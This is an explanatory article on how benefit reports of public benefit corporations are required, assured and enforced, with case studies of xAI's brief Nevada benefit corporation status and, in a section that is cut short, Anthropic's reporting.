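# Benefit Reports of AI Companies That Are Public Benefit Corporations: Independent Assurance and the Disclosure of Unflattering Findings

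## What a benefit report is and what it means to assure one

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, which its directors must weigh alongside stockholders' financial interests. Delaware, where most US public companies are incorporated, created the form in 2013, and several companies that build advanced AI have adopted it, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A PBC must periodically produce a benefit report on how far it has served its stated purpose. Because companies write these reports about themselves, readers have reason to ask whether anyone independent checks them and whether they ever disclose unflattering findings.

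### Why directors owe a report

Under traditional Delaware law, directors must manage a company for the financial benefit of its stockholders, a doctrine called stockholder primacy. Lawyers usually cite a 1919 Michigan case for it, in which the state's supreme court found that Ford's stockholders were entitled to dividends the company had held back to make cheaper products and pay higher wages. *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (Alexander, 2016) recounts how B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006, lobbied state legislatures for an alternative. Alexander, a corporate lawyer, chaired the committee that proposes changes to Delaware's corporation law. Its members disliked the idea at first because they feared it would give boards too much discretion, which managers could abuse when fighting off a hostile takeover.

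The benefit report exists largely because the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) is hard to hold to account. Stockholders can judge a board with a single goal by its returns. A PBC's board has to balance the stockholders' money, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter, so it can defend almost any decision. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only stockholders with a sizeable stake can sue over that balance, and the public that the company promises to benefit cannot. The benefit report is the one routine occasion on which the board must explain how it served the company's stated purpose. Delaware companies must provide it to their stockholders at least every two years. In states that follow the model law drafted by B Lab, companies must produce it every year and publish it.

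For a benefit report, the board sets the objectives, chooses how to measure progress, supplies the facts and assesses its own success. Cooley GO, a law firm's guidance site for start-ups, says that many companies use the report to "tout" their good works.

A PBC has stockholders, raises money from investors and may pay them its profits, whereas a nonprofit has no owners and must keep any surplus for its mission. The two are easy to confuse because in New York and California, as B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) warns, the words "public benefit corporation" can refer to other entities, including nonprofits. PBC status is also different from B Corp certification, a private mark that B Lab awards. The state grants PBC status once a company has put the right language in its charter, and no official tests how much good the company does. Some companies hold both. A corporation that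 wants the B Corp mark generally has to become a benefit corporation first if its state offers the form, but a benefit corporation does not need the mark. B Lab's *What's the difference between a Certified B Corp and a benefit corporation?* states that the legal structure "is not a certification".

### Four things that readers confuse

A company can assess itself against a third-party standard, meaning one written by an outside body. The model law requires a company to use such a standard in its benefit report but does not require an audit of the result. Delaware law makes both the standard and the audit optional.

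In certification, an outside body decides whether a company meets its standard. B Lab used to certify companies that scored at least 80 points on its assessment, but it now sets requirements on seven topics that every company must meet. *Certifying on the New B Lab Standards* (Brown, 2025) describes the procedure that began in 2026. The company assesses itself, and B Lab then assigns an auditor, who spends between one and ten days on the audit, on site or remotely. The auditor sends the company a list of "nonconformities". The company must correct the major ones, such as having no method for setting fair wages, before it can receive a certificate, while minor ones can wait until the next audit. The certificate lasts five years, with further audits during that time. The audits test whether a company meets B Lab's requirements, so a company could pass and still publish a benefit report that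 leaves out its worst year. B Lab calls its two approved audit firms, TO-CERT and SCS Global Services, "assurance partners", which could lead readers to confuse certification with assurance of a benefit report.

In accounting, independent assurance is a conclusion stated by an independent practitioner on whether a company's claims are fairly presented according to set criteria. For a benefit report, the practitioner examines the report itself. A financial audit is similar but covers the accounts, meaning money earned, spent and owed. A company can therefore truthfully say that a large accounting firm audits it every year even if nobody outside the company has examined its benefit report.

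Much outside work does not amount to assurance. A consultant who advises on a company's testing, or a specialist who runs an agreed list of checks and reports the results, may do excellent work, but neither gives a conclusion the public can rely on.

### How an assurance engagement works

Practitioners follow an international standard; the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is its Malaysian edition. Assurance involves at least three parties: the company, the practitioner (usually from an accounting firm) and the readers who use the result.

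The practitioner first distinguishes the subject matter, or what happened, from the company's account of it. In most engagements, the practitioner's conclusion is about the account. A company that writes "we missed four of our six goals" can therefore receive a clean conclusion despite its poor performance, as long as it missed exactly four.

Criteria are the benchmarks against which an outsider can check a claim. Under the standard, they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers must be able to see them. A claim such as "we act responsibly" does not meet these requirements because two competent practitioners could reach opposite conclusions about it. A company may write its own criteria, as long as the result is not misleading. Setting criteria is much of the difficulty in assuring benefit reports, because charters state public purposes in broad terms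 and somebody has to decide what would count as meeting them.

The practitioner then gathers evidence by inspecting records, observing work, repeating calculations or procedures, asking outsiders for confirmation and questioning staff. Evidence from outside the company generally counts for more than evidence from within, as does a document written at the time compared with a later recollection. The practitioner must weigh evidence that contradicts the company's account as well as evidence that supports it. The company must confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant it knows of. If it proposes limits so tight that the practitioner could not reach a conclusion, the practitioner should normally turn the work down.

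Practitioners must be independent, meaning free of compromising influence, and must also appear so to others. Their professional code therefore covers fees, shareholdings, business and family ties, long association with a client and the sale of other services to it. The company may still choose and pay the practitioner, so the protection comes from the profession's rules, which is weaker than having someone else make the appointment.

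Finally, the practitioner writes a conclusion that includes the criteria, the level of assurance and a summary of the work. The conclusion can be clean, qualified (clean "except for" a stated problem) or adverse (the account is wrong in important ways throughout). The practitioner can also decline to conclude for lack of evidence. An adverse conclusion is a judgment about the report, whereas an adverse finding is a failure, harm or missed goal that the company would have a commercial reason to leave out.

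Assurance can be reasonable or limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, stating that "in our opinion" the statement is fairly made. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, relying on interviews and comparisons of figures, and accepts a higher risk. The practitioner then words the conclusion negatively, with a phrase such as "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is wrong, and must add that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Even in a limited engagement, a practitioner who notices something suspicious must investigate until the matter is settled. Reasonable assurance is not certainty either, because practitioners examine samples and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

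### An invented example: "we tested every model before release"

Suppose an AI company releases twelve models in a year and writes in its benefit report, "We tested every model before release." It hires a practitioner to give assurance on that sentence. The ninth model failed its testing by producing working instructions for breaking into a computer network, which the company's policy forbids. Managers released it anyway, with a filter they hoped would catch such requests, and left the failure out of the report.

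At either level, the practitioner first needs definitions. The company proposes that "model" means anything with its own name that customers can use, "tested" means put through a complete run of a listed set of evaluations, and "before release" means before the first customer had access.

For limited assurance, the practitioner might interview the head of testing, ask for the lists of releases and test reports, check that there are twelve of each, and look through two or three of the reports. If there were only eleven test reports, the practitioner would have to find out why. If the checks raised no problems, the practitioner would conclude that nothing suggests the sentence is wrong.

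For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would check whether the release list is complete, perhaps by comparing it with public announcements and server records. The practitioner might also open all twelve test files and check their dates against when customers first had access. If the company relies on a software gate to block untested models, the practitioner would try to confirm that the gate worked all year. If the company had quietly released an untested thirteenth model in August and left it off the list, these checks would probably have found what the lighter work would probably have missed.

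The company did test the ninth model, so its statement that it tested twelve models is true, and the file recording the ninth model's failure is evidence for that statement. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance could read the whole file and still sign a clean opinion. Readers of the report would learn that the company tested twelve models but not how the models performed.

A conscientious practitioner has some grounds for objecting when a company leaves an unfavorable result out of its report. Under the standard, an omission can be a misstatement, and criteria are complete only if reports prepared under them leave out nothing relevant that could reasonably be expected to affect readers' decisions. Before accepting the work, the practitioner may well consider whether the company is reporting its successes and omitting "more significant programs with less favorable outcomes". The practitioner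 must also read the rest of the document, so a claim on another page that every model met the company's safety policy would be a problem if one had not. But a company may ask for assurance on one part of a subject, and the practitioner then judges what is material within that part only. If the engagement covers only whether tests took place, the results lie outside it. Whether a failed test comes to light depends on how hard the practitioner questions the company at the outset, which a reader of the finished report cannot see.

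A different claim would change the outcome. If the criteria required the company to report the result of every test, leaving out the ninth model would make the report false, and a practitioner at either level of assurance would be looking for such omissions. Moving from limited to reasonable assurance makes it more likely that what a company says is true, but does much less to make the company disclose more.

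### Five questions for any benefit report

The same five questions can be put to any company with a public purpose, whichever state's or country's law it falls under.

1. *Was a report made?* A legal duty to write one is no proof that the company did so, and a report that goes only to stockholders may leave no public trace.
2. *Who could read it?* Stockholders, a regulator and the general public have different uses for bad news, and different powers to act on it.
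3. *Whose standard was used?* The company may have written its own yardstick, borrowed one from an outside body or had one imposed on it.
4. *Who checked it?* The answer may be nobody, a certifier looking at the company as a whole, or a practitioner who gave assurance on the report, in which case the level and the exact scope matter.
5. *Does it contain an adverse finding that was not already public?* A company that repeats what the newspapers have printed gives little away. One that discloses a failure nobody outside knew about has paid a price for candour.

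A "no" to the fifth question may mean only that the company had nothing bad to report. It is stronger evidence that the company left something out when another record, such as a court case, a regulator's file or a later leak, shows that something went wrong in the same period and that the company knew.

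## The Delaware statute and the model law

Delaware's entire rule on benefit reports is in Section 366 of its corporation law, which is less than a page long. The Delaware General Assembly created the section in 2013 through *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which took effect on August 1 of that year. Lawmakers have since rewritten the neighboring sections on stockholder votes, directors' duties and lawsuits, but they have not changed the reporting rule.

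The section requires a statement on the public benefit named in the company's charter and on the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects. An AI company with a charter purpose of safe AI therefore has to tell its stockholders how it served that purpose and how it served its users, its workers and anyone else materially affected.

### What a Delaware board must write

The statement has four parts. Much depends on the first, the objectives that the board has established. The law sets no minimum number of objectives and no level of ambition. The board of the invented AI company whose ninth model failed its tests, for example, could adopt "test every model before release" or "release no model that fails its tests". A company whose directors had never discussed objectives would have nothing truthful to write in this part.

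The board must then describe the standards it has adopted to measure progress. A standard here is only a measure, and the directors may invent their own. They might track the testing objective by the share of models with a complete test file, and the release objective by the number of models released after a failed test.

Next, the company must give "objective factual information", based on those standards, about its success in meeting the objectives. This is the only part of the statement that requires evidence, and the board has already decided what that evidence will be about. Under the testing objective, the company reports that it tested all twelve models, without disclosing that the ninth failed. Under the release objective, it would have to tell stockholders that it broke its own rule in one of twelve releases.

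Finally, the company must assess its own success, and this wording is broader. It covers both meeting the objectives and promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people affected. On a natural reading, a board that met every objective but hurt the people it promised to serve should disclose the harm here, though an optimistic self-assessment is hard to prove wrong.

Section 366 sets no deadline within the two years, prescribes no length or format, and does not require a company to file anything with the state. A company that releases twelve models a year could cover 24 in one statement. The section does not make the statement secret, so a company may publish it.

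A company may also commit in its charter or bylaws to report more often, publish the statement, use a third-party standard or obtain a periodic third-party certification, which the Delaware Code describes as "addressing the corporation's promotion of the public benefit". Like the B Corp mark, this certification does not check the accuracy of the statement. The company could hire a practitioner to give assurance on the statement, but section 366 does not mention this.

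Under the 2013 act, a company could remove a charter promise to publish only with the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding shares of every class. Lawmakers repealed that rule in 2020. Such a promise now appears to have no more protection than an ordinary charter term, which stockholders can generally change by simple majority, as Alexander notes of traditional corporations. A founder or parent company with most of the votes could remove it.

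### What the model law adds

Well over 30 states and the District of Columbia have some form of benefit corporation law, according to the online textbook chapter *Benefit Corporations*, and most of these laws follow either Delaware's version or the model that B Lab promoted. The model's reporting requirements are much more demanding. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, sets out the model's two reporting sections, 401 and 402.

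Under the model law, the company must report every year on how it pursued "general public benefit", defined as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", and how much it created. It must do the same for any specific benefit named in its articles. It must also assess its overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard and explain why it chose that standard. If it has switched standards since the last report, or applied the same one differently, it must explain why, which makes it harder to move quietly to an easier standard after a bad year. The report must also list what each director earned as a director and disclose material conflicts of interest between the company and the standard's provider.

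The company sends this report to its shareholders within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year, or together with another annual report. It must post the report on a free part of its website. If it has no website, it must give a free copy to anyone who asks. It may leave directors' pay and "financial or proprietary information" out of the public version. An AI company could try to use that exception to withhold test results. The model requires companies to file the report with the state, but most states dropped that duty, perhaps for lack of money to administer it. Murray lists a dozen jurisdictions that kept the duty, with fees of $10 to $75.

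A company under the model law must describe any circumstances that hindered it in creating public benefit. This is closer to a duty to report bad news than anything in Delaware's text, but it covers obstacles more clearly than harms. A company can satisfy it by mentioning a shortage of chips or a weak economy. Whether releasing a dangerous model "hindered" the public benefit is debatable, and the company itself would decide.

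Another provision of the model law may be more powerful. It requires the report to include an annual compliance statement from the benefit director, a board member with particular responsibility for the public purpose. Under Rhode Island's version, in Trellis' *Preparation of annual benefit report*, if a benefit director resigns, declines to stand again or loses the post, and has written to the company about the circumstances, the company must attach the letter to the report. A director who quit over the ninth model could therefore make the episode public without any auditor.

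The rules on the third-party standard require independence only of the body that writes the standard. A bill before the Maine Legislature defines the standard as one from a body that the company does not control, that has access to the necessary expertise and that consults a balanced range of interests. California adds that the body must have no material financial relationship with the company and must hold a public comment period of at least 30 days. Even these conditions are weakly enforced. Murray found one benefit corporation that named "John Franco", apparently a person, as its third-party standard. No court had ruled on whether one little-known individual could qualify, and a judge would consider the question only if shareholders raised it.

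Under section 401(c) of the model law, neither the benefit report nor the company's assessment of its performance has to be "audited or certified by a third party". Rhode Island enacted this clause almost word for word. Delaware's statute has no such clause, but it does not require an outside check either.

| | Delaware, section 366 | Model law, sections 401 and 402 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every two years | Every year |
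| Readers | Stockholders | Shareholders and the public; also a state office, though most states dropped this |
| Yardstick | The board's own standards | A third-party standard of the company's choice |
| Main contents | Objectives, standards, facts, self-assessment | Account of the benefit pursued and created, self-assessment against the standard, benefit director's statement, directors' pay, conflicts of interest |
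| Setbacks | No separate duty to describe them | Duty to describe what hindered the benefit |
| Outside check of the report | No requirement; certification of the company is optional | No requirement; section 401(c) expressly makes audit and certification unnecessary |
| Penalty for a missing or false report | None in the subchapter | None in the model; a few states add one |

Delaware law does not require a PBC to report annually or publicly, but people who write about AI companies often confuse it with the model law. In February 2026 the Tufts University management professor Alnoor Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, wrote that a PBC "must issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public". That is a fair description of the model law, but OpenAI Group is a Delaware company. OpenAI does have to publish a report every year,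 but because of its agreement with California's attorney general, not its corporate form. Ebrahim is more accurate in adding that the board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

The law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) describes Delaware's rule correctly but wrongly says that other jurisdictions require third-party certification. They require the use of a third-party standard, which a company can download and fill in by itself. B Lab's summary, *Benefit Corporations*, is more accurate and says that reporting requirements differ by state.

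### Who can act on a missing or misleading report

Section 367 of Delaware's law is of little help with reports because it governs suits over how directors balance the three interests they must serve. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares may bring such a suit or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The original 2013 text gave these holders the right to bring a derivative suit, meaning one on the company's behalf. Since 2020 the threshold has applied to every kind of suit over the balance.

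A 2% holding in a large private company can be worth billions of dollars. Ebrahim put OpenAI's value at more than $500 billion in February 2026, so a 2% holding would be worth over $10 billion. By his figures, Microsoft held about 27% and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, about 26%, so either could sue. An employee with $5 million in shares could sue only with other stockholders whose holdings brought the total to 2%. If the company listed on a stock exchange, the same employee could sue alone.

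Even when plaintiffs meet the threshold, directors satisfy their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Alexander expects that a suit would have to show that the board had entirely abandoned one of the three interests or had struck a balance no rational person would accept. Unless a director had a conflict of interest, he adds, the plaintiffs could seek only a court order, not money.

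A holder of a single share who never received a benefit report could perhaps ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the company to produce one. Section 367 does not mention section 366, so on its wording the 2% threshold should not apply. But the subchapter sets no penalty for the breach, and the stockholder would win only a document that the board could keep short, so few people would pay lawyers to bring the case.

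A false report is more serious, because directors who knowingly mislead stockholders can face liability under Delaware's general law on directors' duties. The leniency that section 365 gives to balancing decisions does not obviously extend to lying about them. Proving what the directors knew is difficult. Section 220 of the corporation law lets a stockholder with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, and because section 366 refers to objectives that the board "has established", the board's minutes should show whether it established any. But a stockholder can inspect only records that exist, and cannot use section 220 to make a company write a report it has skipped.

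Section 365(b) provides that a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Members of the public, including users of an AI system whose safety is the company's stated purpose, therefore cannot sue over a statement assuring stockholders that there were no problems.

States that follow the model law have a special lawsuit called the benefit enforcement proceeding. Under the model text, reproduced in Prince's *B Lab Statutory Model*, it is the only way to enforce duties under the benefit corporation chapter. The company itself may bring it, as may holders of 2% of a class of shares or of 5% of a parent company. Some versions also allow suits by directors or by shareholders with smaller stakes. Murray points out that lawyers have little reason to take such cases because the company never has to pay damages for failing to create public benefit.

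It is also unclear how well the proceeding applies to a missing report. Most states' laws allow it for breaches in general without mentioning reports. In 2015 Murray knew of only one state whose law named them, Nevada. Elon Musk's company xAI was later a benefit corporation there for about a year. Joo (2025), a law professor at the University of California, Davis, observes in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* that the model law specifies no consequence for failing to file a report or for filing an inaccurate one. Joo adds that the state where a company incorporates has no authority to police the company's failure to pursue public benefit.

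Joo's example is the clothing company Patagonia, a California benefit corporation that promises a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment" in its articles. In June 2024 it gave 90 customer-service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to one of seven cities and leaving with severance pay. The workers had no standing to bring a benefit enforcement proceeding. Joo thinks even shareholders would have struggled, because the promise is too vague to prove that the company broke it.

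A few states have added penalties. In Minnesota, a company that files its report more than 90 days late loses its benefit status. Murray doubts that this is wise, because a company that no longer wants the status could drop it by not filing, and so avoid the supermajority vote it would otherwise need. New Hampshire's penalty is dissolution. In Florida, courts may award costs and legal fees to shareholders who sue over a missing report, which Murray considers reasonable. These measures mostly address whether a company files a report, and a company could satisfy them with a misleading one.

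Consumer-protection law is the most likely route for outsiders to challenge a false benefit report. State and federal authorities can act against businesses that deceive their customers without owning shares in them. A false claim in a report on a public website could count as deception if customers relied on it or were likely to. If the same claim appeared in a Delaware statement sent only to stockholders, securities law, which forbids material misstatements to investors, would probably be a better fit. In a model-law state, the company might also argue that a customer's case is really a complaint about public benefit, which can be brought only through a benefit enforcement proceeding. An authority would have a stronger case if it relied on a specific false statement, such as "we tested every model", rather than on a failure to do good.

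### The argument over mandatory verification

Neither group of drafters required outside verification. Their reasons had more to do with the reporting system as a whole than with audits, and cost was probably one of them. Clark, who drafted the early benefit corporation laws, and Babson noted that B Lab's standard is free to use online. Certification by B Lab cost between $500 and more than $50,000 a year in 2015, depending on revenue. Many benefit corporations are tiny, and about a quarter of the active ones that Murray examined had no website and probably no budget for auditors.

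The model law's supporters also relied on readers to check the reports. According to their white paper, the third-party standard and the public report together let shareholders and customers judge the company for themselves. Erik Trojian, then B Lab's director of policy, told Murray in 2013 that the market would punish companies that published weak reports.

Delaware's drafters gave companies more choice, letting them decide how often to report beyond the minimum, to whom, and against what standard. Trojian considered this too flexible, objecting to the two-year interval and the lack of any duty to post or file the report. It would have been inconsistent for him to object to the missing audit, since B Lab's own model does not require one. Delaware originally required 90% of each class of shares to approve a conversion to PBC status, but lawmakers cut this to two-thirds in 2015 because, Alexander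 recalls, they feared that hardly anyone would use the form. A compulsory audit would also have deterred companies.

Murray answers the market argument by saying that if public pressure were enough, the statutes would be unnecessary. Fewer than a tenth of the early benefit corporations he checked had produced a report, so readers often had nothing to judge. The market argument is weaker still in Delaware, where customers may never see the report.

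Joo, responding to a book by the law professor Michael Dorff, is harsher. Dorff calls benefit corporation laws good tools for reinforcement but poor ones for enforcement. Joo agrees but thinks this is a more serious criticism than Dorff allows, because the laws let directors follow their consciences or not while "creating the false impression of reform". He accepts that disclosure can change behavior, since companies may improve to avoid having to publish something shameful. But this works only if the shameful fact has to appear in the report, and a company that writes an unaudited narrative about itself can usually leave it out.

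Outside scrutiny has also failed at times, which gives the drafters some support. Under B Lab's old points system, Nestlé's coffee subsidiary Nespresso won certification in 2022. Its published form withheld its lowest hourly wage as "sensitive", and when asked whether it had verified certain labor and environmental practices among its suppliers, the company answered "None of the Above". A year later, Chris King Precision Components, a small bicycle-parts maker with unusually low-waste production, gave up on recertification because of the time and expense. B Lab's only visitor to the factory said he was "not privy" to the certification process. Murray draws a similar warning from the credit-rating agencies, whose judgments proved unreliable in the 2008 financial crisis. Yet the fixed questionnaire did elicit an unflattering answer from Nespresso, on a subject that a company writing its own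 account would have had no reason to raise.

Among the critics, Nass recommends an audit requirement and government oversight in *The viability of benefit corporations*. Murray focuses on filing with the state, real penalties and some regulation of the bodies that write the standards. To show that the expense need not be great, he cites the British regulator of community interest companies, a comparable form. With a part-time head, six staff and a budget under £300,000, it oversaw more than 10,000 companies and achieved nearly complete reporting, though getting reports filed is far easier than checking what is in them. Murray would also exempt companies below a certain revenue, perhaps $1 million. A similar threshold for audits would largely answer the cost objection, because it would spare businesses such as small bakeries an expense that is minor for a company worth hundreds of billions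 of dollars.

An auditor would still need definite criteria, and a positive impact on society "taken as a whole" is too vague to be one. Murray suggests that each company, or preferably the body whose standard it uses, should choose a few measurable items and keep to them for about five years. He proposed this so that readers could follow trends, but it would also give auditors criteria and prevent a company from dropping a measure in the year it turned bad.

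## xAI: about a year as a Nevada benefit corporation

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was a Nevada benefit corporation for about a year. Nevada's law, like the model law, requires an annual public report. xAI apparently never produced one, and it continued to claim benefit corporation status in court after giving it up.

### From ordinary company to benefit corporation

xAI began as an ordinary company. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, lists for-profit articles of incorporation dated March 9, 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices and governance, dates the change to benefit corporation to April 2023. It credits its timeline to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group. The printout dates from April 14 and lists no amendment, so the change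 probably came in the second half of the month.

xAI's benefit corporation status became public in December 2023. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure*, relaying a report by The Information, cites a filing that xAI made in late November. That filing may have repeated a change made in April, or the April date may be wrong. Either way, xAI was a benefit corporation before the end of 2023, and Nevada's law makes no exception for a short first year.

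xAI's charter purpose, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The wording comes almost directly from Nevada's legal definition of general public benefit, which every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. Chapter 78B of the Nevada statutes, *Benefit Corporations*, also lets a company add specific benefits, such as promoting "the arts, sciences or advancement of knowledge". xAI later told a court that Musk had founded it to speed up scientific research, which would have fitted that example, but the quoted purpose mentions neither science nor AI. A report on that purpose would have covered social and environmental performance in general, and need not have discussed whether Grok was safe unless the standard xAI chose covered that.

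### What Nevada required xAI to report

Section 78B.170 requires nearly the same annual report as the model law, including a self-assessment against a third-party standard.

Section 78B.180 requires the board to state whether, in its opinion, the company "failed in any material respect" to pursue its public purpose and, if so, to describe how. Delaware has no comparable direct duty to disclose an adverse finding. Under the model law, a benefit director makes this kind of statement. Nevada has no benefit director, so the whole board makes the statement, and Nevada also lacks the rule that would require a company to attach a departing director's letter to the report.

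The duty has two weaknesses. The board gives the opinion itself, and it judges only whether the company failed to *pursue* its purpose, which is an easier test than whether the company achieved it. Directors who tried to run a clean data center but polluted a neighborhood could honestly write that the company had not failed to pursue its purpose. Readers would then have to learn of the harm from other parts of the report, such as the assessment against the outside standard.

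Nevada law lets a benefit corporation assess its own compliance each year against an outside standard, because the state kept the model law's clause making an audit unnecessary. When the news of xAI's status broke, The Decoder incorrectly reported that the law required an annual assessment by an outsider.

Nevada does, however, restrict who may write that standard. It has the same rules as California on financial independence and public comment, and adds others. Representatives of the industry being measured may hold no more than a third of the seats on the standard-setter's governing body, and the industry may not provide a material share of the standard-setter's funding. The standard-setter must publish its criteria, how it weights them and where its money comes from. The standard must cover the company's effects on its workforce, its customers, the communities around its facilities and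 the environment. xAI could not have satisfied these rules by inventing a few measures of its own, as a Delaware board may.

The result would have been public on xAI's website, with the same omissions that the model law allows. The chapter does not define the "proprietary" information that a company may leave out, so an AI company could argue that the word covers energy use or training data. It would be harder to argue that it covers the board's statement that the company had failed in its purpose.

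The statute does not require a company to file its benefit report with the state. SilverFlume's printout shows an "Annual Report Due Date" of March 31, 2024, but that is probably the deadline for the list of officers and directors that Nevada corporations file each year. The portal gave that date while its own record still showed xAI as an ordinary company.

### When the first report fell due

Nevada, like the model law, allows 120 days after the fiscal year ends to send the report. If xAI used the calendar year, its first fiscal year ended on December 31, 2023, and the report was due by April 29, 2024.

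xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024. Press accounts of the Nevada filing give the date as May 9, ten days after that deadline. On these dates xAI owed its shareholders and the public a report and left the regime without producing one.

xAI likely breached its duty to send a benefit report, but this is not certain. Its fiscal year is not on the public record. If the year ended in any month of 2023, the deadline passed while xAI was still a benefit corporation. If it ended on January 31, 2024, the report was not due until May 30, when xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. xAI could also argue that it planned to send the report with another annual report later in May, which the law permits.

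xAI almost certainly owed no benefit report for the months of 2024 before it gave up its benefit corporation status. A company that gives up the status is no longer subject to the chapter, which does not require a final report. It is less clear whether the exit also cancels a report that was already overdue. The chapter defines a benefit corporation as one that has not ended its status, which favors the company. But it also lets shareholders sue if they held enough shares "at the time of the act or omission", which suggests that they could still sue over a breach that happened before the exit.

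A Nevada company can drop its benefit corporation status simply by amending its charter, which requires two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, the same majority needed to adopt the status. The company does not have to give a reason or tell the public. Shareholders who object when a company adopts the status can make it buy back their shares at market value, but the section on dropping the status gives no such right to shareholders who invested because of the public purpose.

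### What outsiders found in August 2025

The change appeared in Nevada's public records but attracted no attention for more than a year. LASST published its account on August 25, 2025, the same day CNBC reported the story. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes CNBC's findings, xAI had failed to deliver annual reports on its social and environmental impact while it was a benefit corporation. xAI did not answer press questions about the matter.

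MediaPost refers to annual reports in the plural, but xAI was a benefit corporation too briefly to owe more than one, unless its first fiscal year ended unusually early. MediaPost also writes that Musk incorporated xAI as a PBC, although it started as an ordinary company. Neither error affects the main finding. xAI may have sent a report privately to its investors, but the law also required it to post the report online.

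Nevada is the state whose law lists a missing report as a ground for a benefit enforcement proceeding. The company, any director, or its larger shareholders can bring the case, and the court can make the company pay the plaintiff's legal costs if the company broke the rule without justification. A Grok user or a neighbor of an xAI data center could not have sued, and the investors who could have sued belonged to the group that had just voted, by at least two-thirds of every class, to end the duty.

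By giving up its benefit corporation status, xAI avoided a later report that might have been more revealing than the one it missed. CNBC reported that about a month after the exit, xAI started powering its Memphis data center with dozens of gas turbines. xAI and its supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had promised pollution controls that were still not in place in August 2025. By then, the NAACP was suing xAI for alleged violations of the Clean Air Act.

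MediaPost links the two events, writing that xAI changed its environmental approach once it was free of the designation, but the timing alone does not establish a connection. Nevada's law would not have forbidden the turbines, because it requires directors only to consider the environment and the local community, not to put either first. But a company that kept the status would have owed a report on 2024, due by April 30, 2025 if it used the calendar year. That report would have had to assess the company's environmental performance against an outside standard, and the board would have had to say whether the company had failed to pursue a positive impact on "society and the environment". The board might have described the turbines favorably, but it could hardly have left them out.

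### Court papers that still claimed the status

xAI joined as a plaintiff in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding promise to work for the public rather than for profit. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which Musk, Zilis and xAI filed on November 14, 2024, calls xAI "a Nevada benefit corporation" on its title page, although xAI had given up that status six months earlier. The text calls xAI a PBC twice more and states that it was suing to make sure that AI develops safely "for all stakeholders and society at large".

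Musk signed a verification of this complaint under penalty of perjury, stating that its facts were true to the best of his knowledge, information and belief. He based this partly on his position as xAI's chief executive. The signature does not prove that he knew the description was out of date, because a signatory may not check every background fact in a complaint of more than 100 pages, but he was better placed than almost anyone to know.

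OpenAI (2025) repeated the error in its April 2025 counterclaims, describing xAI as a PBC formed under Nevada law. The amendment had by then been on file for eleven months, and OpenAI had good reason to look for weaknesses in its opponent's claims to public spirit.

Musk and xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) repeated the claim on May 22, 2025. A footnote partly explains why. Under a court order, the plaintiffs changed only a few claims, the grammar and the cross-references. They reserved the right to update the facts later, particularly for developments after November 2024, but xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status before then, so the description was already wrong when they first wrote it. CNBC suggested that xAI's retreat had been "so secretive that even [Musk's] attorney appeared to be unaware of the change". If so, the attorney, at least, repeated the claim out of carelessness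 rather than deceit.

Three days after the story broke, xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes the company simply as "a Nevada corporation".

To investors and customers who read the complaints, the label implied that xAI was legally required to serve the public and report on it each year. xAI had produced no report in 2024, so the lack of one in spring 2025 didn't lead anyone to ask whether it still owed one, a question that would have exposed the mistake.

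### Other AI developers with the status

Among the eight large developers that the Future of Life Institute compares, only Anthropic and OpenAI are now PBCs. Apart from xAI, the others are Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are ordinary for-profit businesses. News coverage in 2023 said that xAI's new structure copied those of Anthropic and OpenAI. This was wrong about OpenAI, whose for-profit arm became a PBC only in October 2025.

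Some smaller developers have also described themselves as PBCs, including Inflection AI, which created the Pi chatbot; Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati; and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. If they are Delaware companies, as most venture-backed start-ups are, none of them has to publish a benefit report.

An outsider who found no report on any of their websites could therefore conclude nothing, because a company might have sent its investors a frank account of its failures or nothing at all. Thinking Machines Lab, which launched in February 2025, may not owe its stockholders a first statement until early 2027. A Delaware company that dropped its benefit status after 13 months, as xAI seems to have done in Nevada, would probably never have owed a statement.

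## Anthropic: a statement owed to stockholders, and safety reports made public

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has been a Delaware PBC since 2021. It kept that status when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Unlike xAI, which left outsiders with no report, Anthropic publishes long accounts of how its models could cause harm, some of them unflattering. It does so mostly for reasons other than PBC law, and the one statement that PBC law requires of it does not appear to be public.

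### The purpose in the charter

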